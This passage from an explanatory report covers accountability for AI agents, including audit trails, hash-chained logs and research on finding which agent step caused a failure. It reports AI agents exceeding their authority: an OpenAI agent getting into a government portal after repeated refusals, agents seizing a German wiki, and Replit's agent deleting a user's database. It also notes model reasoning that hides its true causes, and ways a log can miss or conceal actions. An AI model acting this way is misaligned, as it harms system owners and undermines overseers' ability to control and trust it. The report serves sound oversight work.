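The framework sorts incidents by how much investigation they need. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. The company said the Hugging Face intrusion would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The time targets therefore apply mainly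 to incidents less likely to have harmed outsiders.

Publishing such cases slowly makes sense, because a public report on an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. That does not justify delaying a private warning to the owner, who needs the information to make the repair. If OpenAI had applied its 12-day limit to private warnings and counted from 12 August, it would have written to Services Australia by 28 August, almost two weeks earlier than it did.

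The designer also decides what counts as an incident. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The company knew but did not disclose it, and later said the activity was not a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. It acknowledged some other intrusions only after third parties had reported them publicly. OpenAI may have had defensible reasons in each case, but the wiki's owners could not contest its judgement because they did not know about it.

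Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic says it has found no such breach in Australia, so that promise is untested there, though its agents have hacked systems elsewhere. Both companies acknowledged that notification was at their discretion and said they would welcome a law requiring it. The Australian government has since promised to introduce one.

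### Apology, criticism and consequences

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and called its use of a general mailbox unacceptable. Altman told him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here", according to Tom's Hardware. In its apology, OpenAI conceded that it should have handled its response better. It offered support to the affected agencies, money for Australian cyber defences from a US$1 billion global fund, and a task force to learn from the incidents. Kwon apologised again at the start of his evidence to the inquiry.

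The government also criticised itself, and Albanese said its investigation would examine why official systems had failed to detect the breach. He said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way in. A website's owner can watch for repeated refusals, although a popular public site may refuse many innocent requests. The portal was also old, and Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports findings that the agency's security fell short of current best practice.

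These failings help explain why the agent succeeded and why nobody in Australia noticed. They do little to reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because the company chose to run an experimental model with access to the live internet and fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI could know that an agent with such access might do something it had not authorised, even without foreseeing this particular intrusion. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would probably call this a control gap that OpenAI had a duty to close before the run began.

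A penalty now seems unlikely. Marles said in September that the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", and the government sought legal advice. The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, but no police investigation or court has tested that view. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued when the breach became public that governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones for AI.

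## Keeping an audit trail: how it works, and how one lost entries

OpenAI could find the Medicare intrusion because it had kept records of old runs. But between November 2025 and February 2026, it lost records from a different log without noticing. This was the audit log for API customers, which covered account administration, such as who had created an access key or removed a user. It did not record every step of the agents that customers ran on OpenAI's models.

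OpenAI (2026) explained the loss in an incident report on its status page. In November its engineers split a large service into several smaller ones, one of which lacked a correct setting for publishing audit events. Customers could still create keys and remove users, but the log recorded none of the actions this service handled. An unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring of the same system, and there was no alarm for a drop in the number of entries.

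Customers reported the gap. OpenAI opened an incident on 19 February, and its engineers found the faulty setting and released a fix within two and a half hours.

They could not recover everything. The fault had affected 18 types of event. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had no detailed history of changes to the databases, and OpenAI's own copies of that history were incomplete. For six types of event, including changes to access keys, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. For all 18 types it had permanently lost the "actor" field, which identified the user or key behind an action and the network address it came from.

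Suppose someone at the shop created an access key in December and later misused it. The restored log might show when the key was created, but not who created it.

### The record of one refund

An agent's audit trail has to cover much more than account administration. Suppose the shop's agent has refunded £4,000 for a broken £40 kettle. The record of that refund might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
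|---|---|
| Request | Customer's message of 4 March, 10:02: the kettle in order 5512 arrived broken |
| Identity | Refund agent, session 881, acting for the shop |
| Authority | Refunds of up to £100 without staff approval, a limit set by the operations manager on 12 January |
| Model and instruction version | Model release, instructions version 14, payment tool description version 6 |
| Information seen | Order record with a price of £40; returns policy, version 3 |
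| Tool call | Refund "4000" on order 5512 |
| Result | Payment service paid £4,000.00 and returned a transaction number |
| Human approval | None |
| Parent and child tasks | Customer service agent (task 17) passed the payment to the refund agent (task 17.1) |

This record would show that the agent had received the right price but asked for "4000" without a unit, and that the payment service treated the number as pounds. If the product builder has kept old versions of the instructions and the tool description, an investigator can check whether either one specified the unit. The payment went through while the £100 limit was in force, so no software was enforcing the limit. The record would not show why the model gave the amount in pence.

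*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that stores similar information in eight fields for each event. The prototype records the model's proposed action separately from the command that ran, because other software may change or block the action in between. The approval field includes the prompt the approver saw. If an employee had approved the £4,000, that prompt would help show whether they were careless or in a moral crumple zone. Another field records whether the agent was working on a development system or a live one, a distinction that mattered at Replit.

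When one agent gives work to another, the second agent's record includes the limits of the authority the first agent passed on and the hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the first agent's event. An investigator can follow these links back from the payment to the customer's message. When the agents belong to different companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend a signed token, so that the link can be checked without trusting either company.

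The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning text. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this text varies between models and versions and raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property, and that model providers may forbid customers to log it. Investigators lose some leads as a result, though a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused an action.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated failure, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that applied to a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant one. They designed both the failure and the queries, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

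### Five properties of a usable record

A log can record every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five properties that a record needs if an auditor is to determine what an agent did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

They call the most basic property action recoverability and measure it in two ways. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that have a log entry. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that those entries contain. If the agent makes 100 refunds and the log has an entry for each, but every entry holds only two of the eight fields an investigator needs, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

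Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes failed attempts, retries and approvals as well as completed actions. Suppose the payment software blocks a refund of £4,000 because it is over the limit, and the agent then makes 40 refunds of £100. A log of successful payments would show 40 permitted refunds but omit the blocked attempt, which is the only evidence that the agent was getting round the limit.

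Policy checkability means that an auditor can tell from the record whether the agent followed a given rule. Nian and colleagues allow three answers: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If a field that the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry, the record is always insufficient, however many entries the log holds. For example, the rule "staff must approve refunds above £100 before payment" requires the amount, the approver and the times of approval and payment. An OpenAI customer with the rule "only administrators may create access keys" could no longer check it from the log for the affected period, because the actor field was gone.

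Responsibility attribution means that the record makes it possible to trace an action from the tool that performed it, through any agents in between, to the person who started the task. Evidence integrity means that nobody can change the record unnoticed. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of integrity: no protection, a log that allows only additions, a log with entries linked in a hash chain, and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

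They argue that no agent system can be accountable without these properties. This is right if accountability requires a full verdict based on the record, but people sometimes answer for an incident on much less evidence. Replit's chief executive accepted that his platform should have prevented the deletion of Lemkin's database, although the public never saw a complete trail.

The evidence that current agents fall short is also indirect. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Weak security makes a trustworthy log less likely, but the scan did not measure the logs. The researchers have not yet audited any working system for all five properties.

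### Who approved the change

The refund record shows that the agent was running version 14 of its instructions, but not who decided to release that version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that covers such decisions. It records the training data, test results, releases and changes of settings that led to a system's current state. It also records human approvals, waivers of the usual checks, and formal statements, for example that a required evaluation is complete. Each of these decisions is recorded with a named owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions.

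They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Without an audit trail, the bank's investigators might have to search test records, configuration files and emails to find out which version the customer used and who approved it. At the shop, the trail might show that an engineer shortened the refund instructions on 2 March and removed the sentence about pounds, and that a product manager approved the change without repeating the refund tests. Investigators could then identify people who had real control over the fault.

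Ojewale and colleagues also released a small open-source library that adds this kind of logging to common software for training and running models. A command-line tool lets managers record approvals without editing any code. The researchers describe the overhead as modest but report no timings.

Nian and colleagues point out that this trail covers the life of the model but omits the agent's tool calls, retries and delegated tasks. A designer therefore needs records of both, linked by version numbers. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even then, the trail shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another.

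### How a hash chain exposes changes

A designer or an intruder may have reason to alter a log after something goes wrong. A hash chain makes many alterations detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two different records with the same hash.

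The logging software computes each new hash from the new record and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The refund might produce three records:

- r₁: the customer reports a broken kettle, so h₁ = H(h₀, r₁)
- r₂: the agent refunds £4,000, so h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)
- r₃: the agent emails the customer, so h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

Suppose someone later changes the amount in r₂ to £40. An auditor who recomputes the chain will get a different h₂ from the stored one. h₃ will differ too, because h₂ is part of its input, and so will every later hash in the log.

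A forger with full control of the log can make an altered chain pass the check by recomputing h₂ and h₃ and replacing the stored values. Deleting r₃ is even easier, because r₁ and r₂ form a valid chain without it. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of h₃ kept where the forger cannot reach it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions but missed changes to the last event, because no later event contained its hash.

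Their full system caught all of them. It groups events into batches of 100 and combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole batch. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that an event belongs to a batch, the operator needs to disclose only that event's record and about seven hashes, since log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6. The system also combines each batch's hash with the previous batch's, so a missing batch leaves a gap.

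The recorder then publishes the combined hash on a public blockchain, which neither the operator nor an intruder can easily rewrite. This also exposes an operator who shows different histories to different people, because only one version can match the published hash, even though each may be a valid chain.

A blockchain is often unnecessary. The shop could send its latest hash to an auditor or a timestamping service every hour. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a public blockchain is justified mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone neutral. In either case, a forger can rewrite whatever the operator has logged since it last sent out a hash. At one event a second and 100 events a batch, that is up to 100 seconds of entries. An intruder who controls the agent's computer can also write false entries from then on, and the chain will protect them just as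 it protects true ones.

### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects only the records that reach it. If the software never writes r₂, it computes the hash of the next record, the email, from h₁. The chain then has no break, and it matches any copy of the latest hash that an auditor holds. OpenAI's missing events never reached the log, so a hash chain would not by itself have exposed the loss.

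*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a general version of this point. If an agent takes an unapproved action and never records it, the log can be exactly the same as if a person had approved everything the agent did. An auditor who has only that log cannot tell which happened, however strong its signatures are. The paper also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, but a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

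One remedy is to number events where they occur. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording events at five points that an agent must pass to act: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, changes to stored memory, and delegation. Each channel at these points has its own counter. If the payment tool's events arrive with the numbers 41, 42 and 44, event 43 is missing, and the system can raise an alarm as soon as 44 arrives. The tool has to number its events before sending them, because if the log numbered them on arrival, a lost event would leave no gap.

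HANSARD is a proposed design, and its counters cover only the channels that the designer has connected. The counters alone would probably not have revealed OpenAI's loss, because a gap shows only when a later number arrives, and the faulty service seems to have lost every event of the affected kinds. The service would also have needed to report its latest count regularly by a separate route, so that a missing report or a mismatch would raise an alarm. A simpler safeguard is to send a harmless test event through every service each hour and check that it reaches the log.

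Another remedy is volume alarms, which OpenAI has now added for each type of event. An alarm on the whole log could miss the loss of a type that normally makes up 1% of entries, because a 1% drop in the total could easily be ordinary variation. But if a type that normally produces 1,000 entries a day suddenly produces none, there is almost certainly a fault.

An individual customer has much less data to judge from. If a customer creates an average of two keys a day, independently of one another, about one day in seven will have none by chance (e⁻² ≈ 0.135). OpenAI could see the combined volume for all its customers, so it was far better placed to notice the loss than the people who reported it. But volume alarms do little to catch an agent or employee who leaves out a single refund.

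To find a single missing entry, an auditor needs a second record from the system that received the action. The payment service keeps its own list of refunds. If it lists 1,000 and the agent's log has 999, the auditor can identify the missing refund by its transaction number. The auditor should also check for refunds in the agent's log that the payment service never made.

The table shows which changes each method would expose, assuming that the forger cannot alter the outside copies.

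| What happens to the log | Hash chain alone | Chain, with latest hash held elsewhere | Receiving system's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the amount in r₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone edits r₂ and recomputes every later hash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone cuts off r₃ | No | Yes | Yes |
| The software never writes r₂ | No | No | Yes |

A second record may not settle what happened. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and intact, and it lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Until another record identifies the sender, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent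 broke the rule. Giving the agent its own account would have ruled out the possibility that a person sent the email.

OpenAI could have made a similar comparison. Its databases held customers' current access keys, so a daily check for keys with no creation event in the log would probably have exposed the loss within about a day. The check would not have shown who created the keys. OpenAI says it is adding actor details to its databases, which gives it a second source if the log fails again.

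Investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of a lost record from an agent's output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, it attributed only about 22 to 24% of the material correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Such methods cannot restore an approval or a tool call that left no trace.

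Zhao and colleagues argue that auditors should not treat a lost record as proof of a violation, and should report the loss as a separate failing. This is fair to a designer whose storage breaks down. But if a missing record never counts against a designer, a careless or dishonest one has less reason to keep good records. A forum could reasonably demand more explanation when the designer controlled the log and ignored obvious ways of protecting it.

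### What logging costs

Writing the records takes very little time. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests with 10,000 simulated events, ordinary logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, while the full recorder took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. About one event in 100 took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software was completing a batch and signing it for the blockchain. When the researchers replayed 38 events from real coding sessions, the recorder added about 14 microseconds per event.

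Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with nearly $6,900 on Ethereum itself. These figures assume batches of 100 and particular transaction fees, which change constantly.

Checking each action before it runs takes longer than recording it. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a tool some of them developed. It examines every tool call, compares it with a set of rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, the whole process added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay.

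Storage can cost much more, depending on what the designer keeps. A million events a day, at 512 bytes each, take up about 190 gigabytes a year. If the designer also saves 20 kilobytes of web pages or documents for each event, the total rises to more than seven terabytes. Staff time, which none of these measurements include, may be a larger expense still, because somebody has to respond to alarms and search the records after an incident.

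### Privacy and retention

A detailed trail contains what customers wrote, what the agent read about them and which employees approved its actions. Anyone who steals the log gets all of this in one place. Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimizing personal content, preferring facts such as times and version numbers to full text, and redacting what remains. They also warn against using audit logs to justify surveillance of workers or users.

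Storing a hash in place of a document protects privacy only partly. If the hidden value is short and predictable, such as a phone number, an attacker can hash every possible number until one matches. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a document is the one the agent read, but only if someone has kept a copy.

The Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event and stores them separately from the chain, which holds only a hash of the contents and a few basic facts. Each event has its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of 1,000 without revealing the rest. But the software derives all the keys for a batch from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

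This design also eases a conflict between privacy and tamper evidence. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks the shop to erase her data. Deleting her records would break the chain, but destroying the key makes their contents unreadable and leaves the chain intact. The shop must also destroy or replace anything the software could use to derive the key again, while keeping other customers' records readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European data protection law.

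How long to keep a trail depends partly on how long faults stay hidden. Customers reported the missing audit events about three months after the loss began, longer than OpenAI took to find the Medicare intrusion. But keeping every customer's messages for years would create a different risk. A reasonable compromise is to keep the basic facts of each action for years and the full contents for some months, or longer for sessions under investigation. Some laws set minimum retention periods.

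### Who runs the log and who can read it

Several parties share the duty to keep an audit trail. The agent's developer has to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and, where possible, the model's reasoning and rejected plans, which is more than the Flight Recorder stores. The developer should also give users a readable list of what the agent did for them. The deployer has to adapt the logging to its own use, protect the records from tampering, and set up alerts that help its staff respond to incidents. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records consistent, including across companies.

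This division works only if each party can check its part, and often one cannot. OpenAI's customers depended on a log that OpenAI ran, and could not inspect the service that had stopped sending events to it. OpenAI advised affected customers to consider using their own identity and change-management records as a second source. A large company may have such records, but a small one probably does not. Whoever runs the log should therefore have to show that it works, for example by publishing the results of regular test events.

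The agent should be able to add log entries only through the recording software, and should not be able to edit or delete them. The engineer who shortened the refund instructions shouldn't be able to delete the record of that change either. Digital signatures help with this only if the engineer does not hold the signing key. A signature also cannot prove that nobody altered the log before it was signed.

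The people with the strongest reason to read a log often have no access to it. The customer and the courier company in the earlier example would have to ask the shop or the product builder for the relevant entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations share signed summaries and references without handing over the underlying data. An outsider could use such a summary to check that two companies' records refer to the same event, but would still need that data to judge whether the action was proper. Ojewale and colleagues also recommend recording who inspects the log and when.

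### Blocking an action or recording it

Some people argue that designers should concentrate on blocking harmful actions, because a record helps only after the damage is done. The £4,000 refund and the deletion of Lemkin's data support this, since technical limits would probably have prevented both.

Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters a great deal, but argue that records are still needed because someone may have to explain why the software blocked one action and allowed another, or find out who overrode a block. They add that one checkpoint can both block actions and keep records. Aegis allows each tool call, blocks it or holds it for human review, and records the decision.

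The test results for Aegis also show why blocking alone is not enough. It stopped all 48 attacks, but by the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. Even that bound assumes that real attacks resemble the ones the researchers selected. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that made 100,000 harmless calls a day would trigger about 1,200 false alarms. Without records, the designer could not find out which attacks had succeeded or which rules were obstructing ordinary work. The researchers obtained all these results with their own tools, and say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

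Their reply is less convincing as a guide to priorities. Recording takes little extra work once a checkpoint exists, but a small product builder may not have the staff to write good rules, review the held calls and investigate the log. The builder should block or require approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, before spending much on detailed records. Records matter more when no simple rule can identify a bad action beforehand. Payment software can't distinguish a £40 refund to a customer who lied about a broken kettle from a refund to an honest one. To judge whether the agent should have noticed the lie, an investigator needs to know what information it had.

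## From record to cause: experiments on finding the step that failed

An investigator with a complete audit trail still has to work out which agent and which step caused a run to fail. Researchers call this failure attribution. It is hardest in multi-agent systems, where agents with different roles pass work to one another, because one agent's mistake may become apparent only after others have built on it.

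Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the agent and step that caused a failure, using a collection of failures called Who&When. Their best methods identified the right agent about half the time and the right step about one time in seven. Scores have since risen a great deal, but later studies found that experts often disagree about which step caused the failure.

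### Collecting and labelling the failures

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested multi-agent systems on GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of practical questions that require tools such as a web browser, and kept the logs of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five specialised agents. The generated teams took at most 10 steps per run, while Magentic-One took up to 130.

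Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent most responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. They were unsure of between 15 and 30% of their labels, and discussed these until everyone agreed. They then checked one another's work. The whole process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, partly because an expert sometimes had to visit the same websites as the agent to see whether it had overlooked something.

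They were looking for the "decisive error". Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistaken action of agent i at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and call the changed run τ^(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The experts had to imagine the changed run from the log. In the definition, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which leaves some doubt about how the later agents would behave. If they all act correctly, almost any early mistake will count as decisive, but many will not if the agents carry on as they normally would.

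### One payment, three answers

Suppose the shop uses three agents to restock kettles. The planner writes a vague order: "Find the supplier's price and pay for 100 kettles." The search agent returns £25 per kettle from last year's price list, but the price is now £20. The payment agent then pays £2,500, even though it had the supplier's invoice for £2,000 and instructions to compare the two amounts.

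The planner made the first error by not asking for the current price in its order. The payment agent had the last chance to stop the loss. But a different result from the search agent may be what would have saved the task. If the old price list was the top search result and had no date, the search agent would usually have returned £25 even with a clearer order, and the payment agent would have paid it. If the search agent had returned the right price, the payment would have been correct.

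Researchers use rules that differ in much this way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, place the failure at the point where it becomes inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent, here the payment agent. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a model to prefer the first step where an agent had enough information to act correctly but still introduced the error. That rule probably points to the search agent, since the planner's order contained no wrong price.

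### What the 2025 methods achieved

Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the mistake in a log. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and identifies an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the entries in order and stops at the first one it classifies as a mistake. In binary search, it chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains.

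The table averages each method's results for the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best scores, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, came from different methods, though the paper's abstract attributes both to "the best method". The all-at-once method was best at naming the agent but worse than guessing at naming the step. The researchers suggest that a model needs the whole log to compare what the agents did, but has trouble picking one entry out of a long text.

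The best of the three methods found the exact step that failed in 8.8% of Magentic-One's runs, or about five of 58 logs, compared with two or three for guessing. Accuracy fell almost to zero in the longest logs.

The methods were more useful in aggregate, where all three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made the most decisive errors. A designer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but it would not help a supplier or customer who wants to know what went wrong with one payment.

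### Higher scores on newer tests

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) now has the best results on the original 184 logs. In its method, a model maps which earlier steps each step took information from. The model then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing among the suspicious steps. With the GLM-5.2 model, the method identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%.

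Better models explain part of the gain. When Deng and colleagues reran the 2025 binary search with three 2026 models, it found the exact step in 31.5 to 37.5% of cases, compared with about 16% for GPT-4o with every log weighted equally.

Scores are higher still on Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Each failure therefore has a known cause. On 300 of the text runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time.

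The failed step remains much harder to find in long, natural failures. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, compared with 7.5 in Who&When Pro. In half of the LongRCA runs, at least 48 steps followed the original error.

| Test | Failures | Best result: agent or role | Best result: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 methods | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
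| Who&When, DeFA | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text sample, DeFA | 300 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Even the 51.1% score for roles in LongRCA Bench is only 10.8 percentage points better than always naming the role most often at fault in each of the five sources of tasks, which would score 40.3%.

The gap between 80.3% and 24.1% probably reflects more than length, because inserted errors can be easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words in each step's reasoning. It could not compare steps, so it could not check a statement against earlier evidence, yet it found 95 to 100% of the faulty steps in the two Who&When Pro systems that record reasoning. On a different collection, a similar classifier scored 65.7% on inserted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on natural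 errors, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. Investigators of real incidents should therefore give more weight to results on natural failures.

A step's position can also reveal whether it is labelled as the failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step correctly identified the failure 67 to 96% of the time in the data they examined. Many of these agents had failed by stopping too early, and the convention is to label the point where the agent stopped as the failure.

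Their study also suggests that not every failure has a decisive step. They examined 596 failures by simulated customer service agents, looking for an action after which success was no longer possible. They found such an action in only 66 cases (11%). In the rest, the agent had left something undone that it could still have done. For example, if the refund agent never opens the returns policy, no entry in its log shows when it should have.

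### How far people agree

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and the people who write the labels often disagree. When two annotators independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, they chose steps that were more than 20 steps apart.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts marked every step they considered at fault in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations. The study's design may exaggerate the disagreement, since experts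 who can mark any number of steps have more chances to differ.

Clear rules and practice seem to help annotators agree on which step failed. In *Repair or Resample?*, a study of 536 failures on web tasks by Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), three annotators worked through practice cases and then looked for the earliest step that someone could have acted on. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of cases. But annotators who share a rule agree partly because the rule already determines whether the planner, the search agent or the payment agent is the right answer. Investigators should therefore state in their reports which rule they used and list the other plausible steps.

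### What a fuller record adds

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they were responding to. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the dataset's cases, a developer could not reliably find the fault from such a log. They collected 220 new failures with full inputs and settings, and measured how much the extra information helped. Their method found the right step 17% of the time with outputs alone, 30% with the complete record, and 33% when it could also rerun the system. It named the right agent 54%, 66% and 67% of the time, respectively.

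In the kettle case, the payment agent's output would show only a transfer of £2,500, but its inputs would include the £2,000 invoice.

### What the model's reasoning can show

An agent's written reasoning can help locate a fault. Three models had 56 to 59% accuracy at finding the faulty step in the logs of an agent that plays text games. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning from the logs, accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. The errors in those logs had been inserted, so the reasoning may have been unusually revealing.

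Suppose the search agent had written, "This list has no date, but it is the top result, so I will use it." An investigator could then test whether the agent often trusts undated pages. But the sentence would not prove that the agent chose the list for that reason.

Researchers study this problem by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, it was part of the cause, and a faithful account would mention it. According to research cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), when models trained to reason rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that change their answers when someone reorders the options, then give a logical-sounding explanation that omits the reordering. It also describes models that make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it before answering, without writing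 down the correction. An investigator reading that reasoning could find a mistake that had no effect on the outcome.

Written reasoning is better evidence for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but that models may keep writing long after settling on an answer. The steps of a long calculation are therefore probably better evidence than a sentence justifying the choice of a web page. Reasoning models write more faithful reasoning than other models, according to work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), although the results vary with the model and the task.

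Reasoning written before an action can at least have influenced it, unlike the account that the Replit agent gave afterwards.

### Replay

Replay tests a suspected cause more directly. The investigator restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, changes only that step, and lets the same agents continue. If the task now succeeds, the step may have been part of the cause.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well 13 models could diagnose failures in a simulated online shop. Each model read a failed run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The researchers then replayed the run five times with the replacement. They also replayed it five times with the original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help. They call the difference between the two success rates "causal repair".

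In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Several models replaced the email, and the task then succeeded in all five replays. With the original email it had succeeded in one of five, so the causal repair was 80 points. Another model changed the refund, which came one step before the email, and this reduced the successes from three in five to none.

The best model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points for causal repair across 62 failures. The differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that none of the models could repair, perhaps because these contained several independent mistakes.

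An investigator could use the same method on the kettle payment, in a test environment that moves no real money. These invented results show what might happen in ten replays of each version.

| Action | Correct payments with the original action | Correct payments with a corrected action |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's order | 1 | 3 |
| Search agent's price | 1 | 9 |
| Payment agent's transfer | 0 | 10 |

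The search agent's price and the payment agent's transfer clearly mattered, but it is uncertain whether the planner's order did. Even if correcting the order made no difference and both versions succeeded one time in five, their success counts would differ by two or more in about 40% of such comparisons. Reliably telling a success rate of 10% from one of 30% would take about 60 replays of each version. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that a single pair of random continuations does not establish what one action caused.

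Luan and colleagues show how unstable agents can be. They repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 39 failed at least once. In another case, they restored the same history three times and got three different unsupported answers.

A rerun can also succeed without correcting the fault. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents could not find the weather records in either run, but in the rerun they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and that happened to be the accepted answer.

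The outside world may have changed too. Luan and colleagues' software supplies recorded results up to the chosen step, but after that the agents use live services. In one replay, Wikipedia's server rejected a request it had accepted in the original run. In the kettle case, the supplier may since have removed the old price list, and the search agent would find the right price whether or not anyone had corrected its behaviour. Stored copies of web pages help only until the agent requests a page that nobody saved. The model's provider may also have changed the model.

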